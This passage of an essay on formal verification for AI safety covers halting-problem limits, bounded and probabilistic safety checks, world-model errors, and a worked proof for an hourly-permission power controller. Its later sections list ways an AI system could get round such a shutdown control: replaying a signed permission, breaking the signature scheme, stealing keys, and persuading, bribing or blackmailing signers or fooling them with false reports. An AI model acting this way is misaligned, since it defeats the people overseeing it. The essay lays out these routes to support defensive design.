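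### Why the limit leaves room for safeguards

Turing proved that no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether it will finish. As *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2014) points out, this doesn't rule out an algorithm that works for some programs. A laboratory can therefore use a checker that is allowed to reject programs it can't verify. For example, the checker might accept only programs in which every loop counts down from a fixed number. All of these programs finish, and checking the rule is easy. The checker would reject many other programs that also finish, but it would never accept one that runs forever.

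Proof-carrying code applies the same idea more flexibly. The computer runs a program only if it comes with a valid proof that it is safe, so nobody has to decide whether programs without one are safe. This also blocks safe programs for which nobody has found a proof.

Alfonseca and colleagues rejected this answer. They think restricted programs can't contain a superintelligence, because people would want it to work on problems such as epidemics and climate change, which would require a general-purpose programming language and the state of the world as input. To show how hard even tiny programs can be to analyze, they discuss *busy beavers*, the simple machines that write the most symbols before stopping. The best machine known with five internal states ran for 47,176,870 steps, and when they wrote, nobody had proved whether about 40 others would ever stop.

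In 2024, an online collaboration used a computer-checked proof to settle which five-state Turing machines eventually stop, even though no general method works for machines of every size. Size remains a serious obstacle. Alfonseca and colleagues report a six-state machine that runs for more than 10³⁶⁵³⁴ steps before it stops, and an AI model is vastly more complicated than that. Their objection is strong against a proof about an entire superintelligence, but weak against a proof about a small controller between the superintelligence and its power supply, because the controller can be kept simple when it doesn't have to do the superintelligence's work.

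People can also limit the time a guarantee covers. Nayebi proved that an inspector can efficiently check whether a given agent will violate his conditions within a fixed number of steps. The method uses random choices, so it has a small chance of error. In principle, the developer could prove the result to the inspector without revealing the model's weights or its users' records. This could help with the international inspections described in the previous section, which governments may resist for fear of exposing secrets.

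A check of 10,000 steps doesn't cover any later steps. Nayebi has in mind the length of current safety tests, which is thousands of tokens (the short pieces of text that a language model reads and writes). A research agent, however, may work for days. The laboratory would have to stop the agent before the guarantee ran out and check it again in its new state. Random checks can also miss rare failures. If an inspector samples 3,000 runs and finds no violation, the failure rate is probably below 0.1%, but an agent that makes a million such runs could still fail hundreds of times.

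Nayebi doubts that people will restrict themselves to agents whose safety they can decide in general, so he relies on fixed periods and probabilities, along with several layers of detection and response.

### Mistakes that a valid proof can't reveal

A program can meet its specification and still do harm that the specification doesn't cover. For example, a proof that nobody can log in without a valid password doesn't stop an AI system from persuading an employee to reveal one. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that a measure which usually tracks harm may stop doing so once a capable system optimises it. They suggest having AI systems criticise specifications and look for cases where two versions give different results. That would help people find omissions, but they would also have to rely on the AI systems' honesty and on their own judgement of the answers.

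They add that other approaches to safety also need to state what the system should do. This is a fair reply to anyone who proposes a different objective for the system. The objection is much less serious for an off switch, since "no power without permission" is far easier to define than "no harm to people".

The world model may be wrong too. Dalrymple and colleagues show how quickly small errors add up. If the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a system that is provably safe in the model for *n* steps is safe in reality with a probability of at least:

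(1 − ε)ⁿ

With one step per hour, a year has 8,760 steps. If ε is one in a million, the system has at least a 99.1% chance of a safe year. If ε is one in 10,000, that guaranteed minimum falls to 42%. A capable system could also make errors more likely by steering towards situations that the model describes poorly.

Dalrymple and colleagues reply that if a system is dangerous because it can reliably carry out complicated plans, it must be possible to model the world it acts in accurately. But the system only has to predict the results of its own plan, while the verifier has to predict the results of everything the system might do. Their suggestion for modelling people is more convincing. The model can list everything a person might do instead of predicting what she will do, and the verifier can require the system to be safe in every case.

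In *On Controllability of AI* (2020), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel objects that a proof based on today's physics might become irrelevant when physicists revise their theories. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that current theories are already accurate enough in the conditions where computers operate, and that a specification can require the system to stay within those conditions. Flaws in ordinary hardware are probably a bigger worry than new physics. In the Rowhammer attack, for example, a program reads the same rows of memory so often that electrical interference changes the data in neighbouring rows, which a proof about the software would assume can't happen.

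Tegmark and Omohundro want to extend proofs down to the chips and sensors, and to have devices erase their secret keys if they detect tampering. An attacker could then shut down a machine by setting off its tamper alarm. For an off switch, that is at least safer than failing to shut the machine down, unless the machine runs something people can't do without.

The objection about neural networks is harder to answer, because a large language model consists of billions of numbers that nobody wrote by hand, and nobody has a precise description of what most of them do. Tegmark and Omohundro expect that the powerful systems people eventually deploy won't be neural networks. Instead, people would train a network to discover a method, then use AI to extract the method and rewrite it as ordinary code. They concede that a network may need to be as intelligent as a person to explain its own knowledge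 in this way, and by then it could be too late. Their alternative is to have a second AI system study the network from the inside. Nobody has shown that either approach would work for everything a leading model can do.

A laboratory could avoid the problem by asking for proofs about a network's output. For example, it could accept changes to its training code only if they came with a proof that the safety check still runs. A proof checker would then have rejected the supposed speed-up that an engineer approved in the first section. The obstacle from Löb's theorem wouldn't arise, because the proof would be about the code. Requiring these proofs would preserve the safety check from one generation to the next, provided that nobody let the AI systems rewrite the proof checker to make it faster. But the proofs couldn't show that the next model, a new network trained by that code, was disposed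 to accept shutdown.

### A controller that needs permission every hour

Proof works best on small components with clear boundaries. *Safe-SDL* (2026), which covers AI-run laboratories, lists emergency shutdown sequences among the parts most worth verifying. Tegmark and Omohundro also propose a kill switch that depends on digital tokens that soon expire. They compare it to breeding dangerous bacteria that need a rare chemical and so die if they escape the laboratory.

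Suppose a laboratory puts a simple default-off controller on the power line to its computers. The controller has a timer that counts seconds, and it follows four rules:

1. When the controller starts, the timer is at zero.
2. When a valid signed permission arrives, the timer is set to 3,600.
3. Every second, the timer falls by one unless it is already at zero.
4. The power is on only while the timer is above zero.

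The laboratory wants to prove that the power is always off once an hour has passed without a valid permission. Let *t* be the number on the timer and *s* the number of seconds since the last valid permission. It is enough to prove that this is always true:

t ≤ max(0, 3600 − s)

The statement is true at the start, because *t* is zero and the right-hand side is never negative. When a valid permission arrives, *s* is zero and *t* is 3,600, so the two sides are equal. Each second, the right-hand side falls by at most one, and *t* falls by one unless it is already zero. No other message or event can change *t*, so the statement is always true. Once *s* reaches 3,600, *t* must be zero and the power is off.

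The proof doesn't depend on anything about the AI system, so it holds however capable the system becomes. It also covers every message anyone could send, which no amount of testing could do.

Attempting a proof can also uncover mistakes. Suppose the second rule had made each permission add 3,600 seconds. The proof would fail at that step, because 24 permissions in a row would keep the power on for a day. *Safe-SDL* notes that failed proofs often reveal unusual cases that ordinary tests miss.

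But a mistake in the specification can go unnoticed. If "valid" meant only "correctly signed", the proof would still hold, but an AI system could record one permission and send it again every hour. To prevent this, the definition has to require each permission to answer a new random number, as Petrie's chip licences do. The proof also depends on assumptions about everything outside the four rules.

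| What the proof covers | What it assumes |
|---|---|
| The timer reaches zero within an hour of the last valid permission | The clock runs at the right speed |
| No other message restarts the timer | Nobody else can sign a permission |
| The controller orders the power off when the timer reaches zero | The switch opens, and the computers have no other source of power |

If the clock ran at half speed, an hour's permission would last two hours. If someone had connected a backup generator on the wrong side of the controller, the computers would keep running even if the controller worked exactly as proved. Engineers can check the clock and the wiring with ordinary inspections, but would have to repeat them whenever anyone altered the building. The proof does not cover copies of the AI system in other buildings.

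The assumption about signatures is partly mathematical. Some common signature schemes are secure only if factoring large numbers is hard. Nobody has proved that it is, and a large enough quantum computer could do it quickly. An AI system exceptionally good at mathematics might find a fast method for ordinary computers too. The system could then sign its own permissions, even though the proof about the controller would still be valid.

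Stealing the key would be simpler than defeating a lock that has been proven secure. Tegmark and Omohundro repeat a well-known claim, which the US Air Force has denied, that the code protecting American nuclear missiles from unauthorised launch was "00000000" for 15 years. If the claim is true, a proof that the lock worked would not have stopped someone from guessing the code.

The people who sign have to be *vigilant* in Carey and Everitt's sense for each of the 8,760 decisions they make a year. After a few months without trouble, they might write a script that signs automatically, and the controller would treat those permissions like any others. Tegmark and Omohundro also warn that an AI system could persuade, bribe or blackmail a small group of people with this much power. The laboratory could require two signatures from people who don't work together, but if both rely on the same report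 from the AI system, a false report could easily fool them both.
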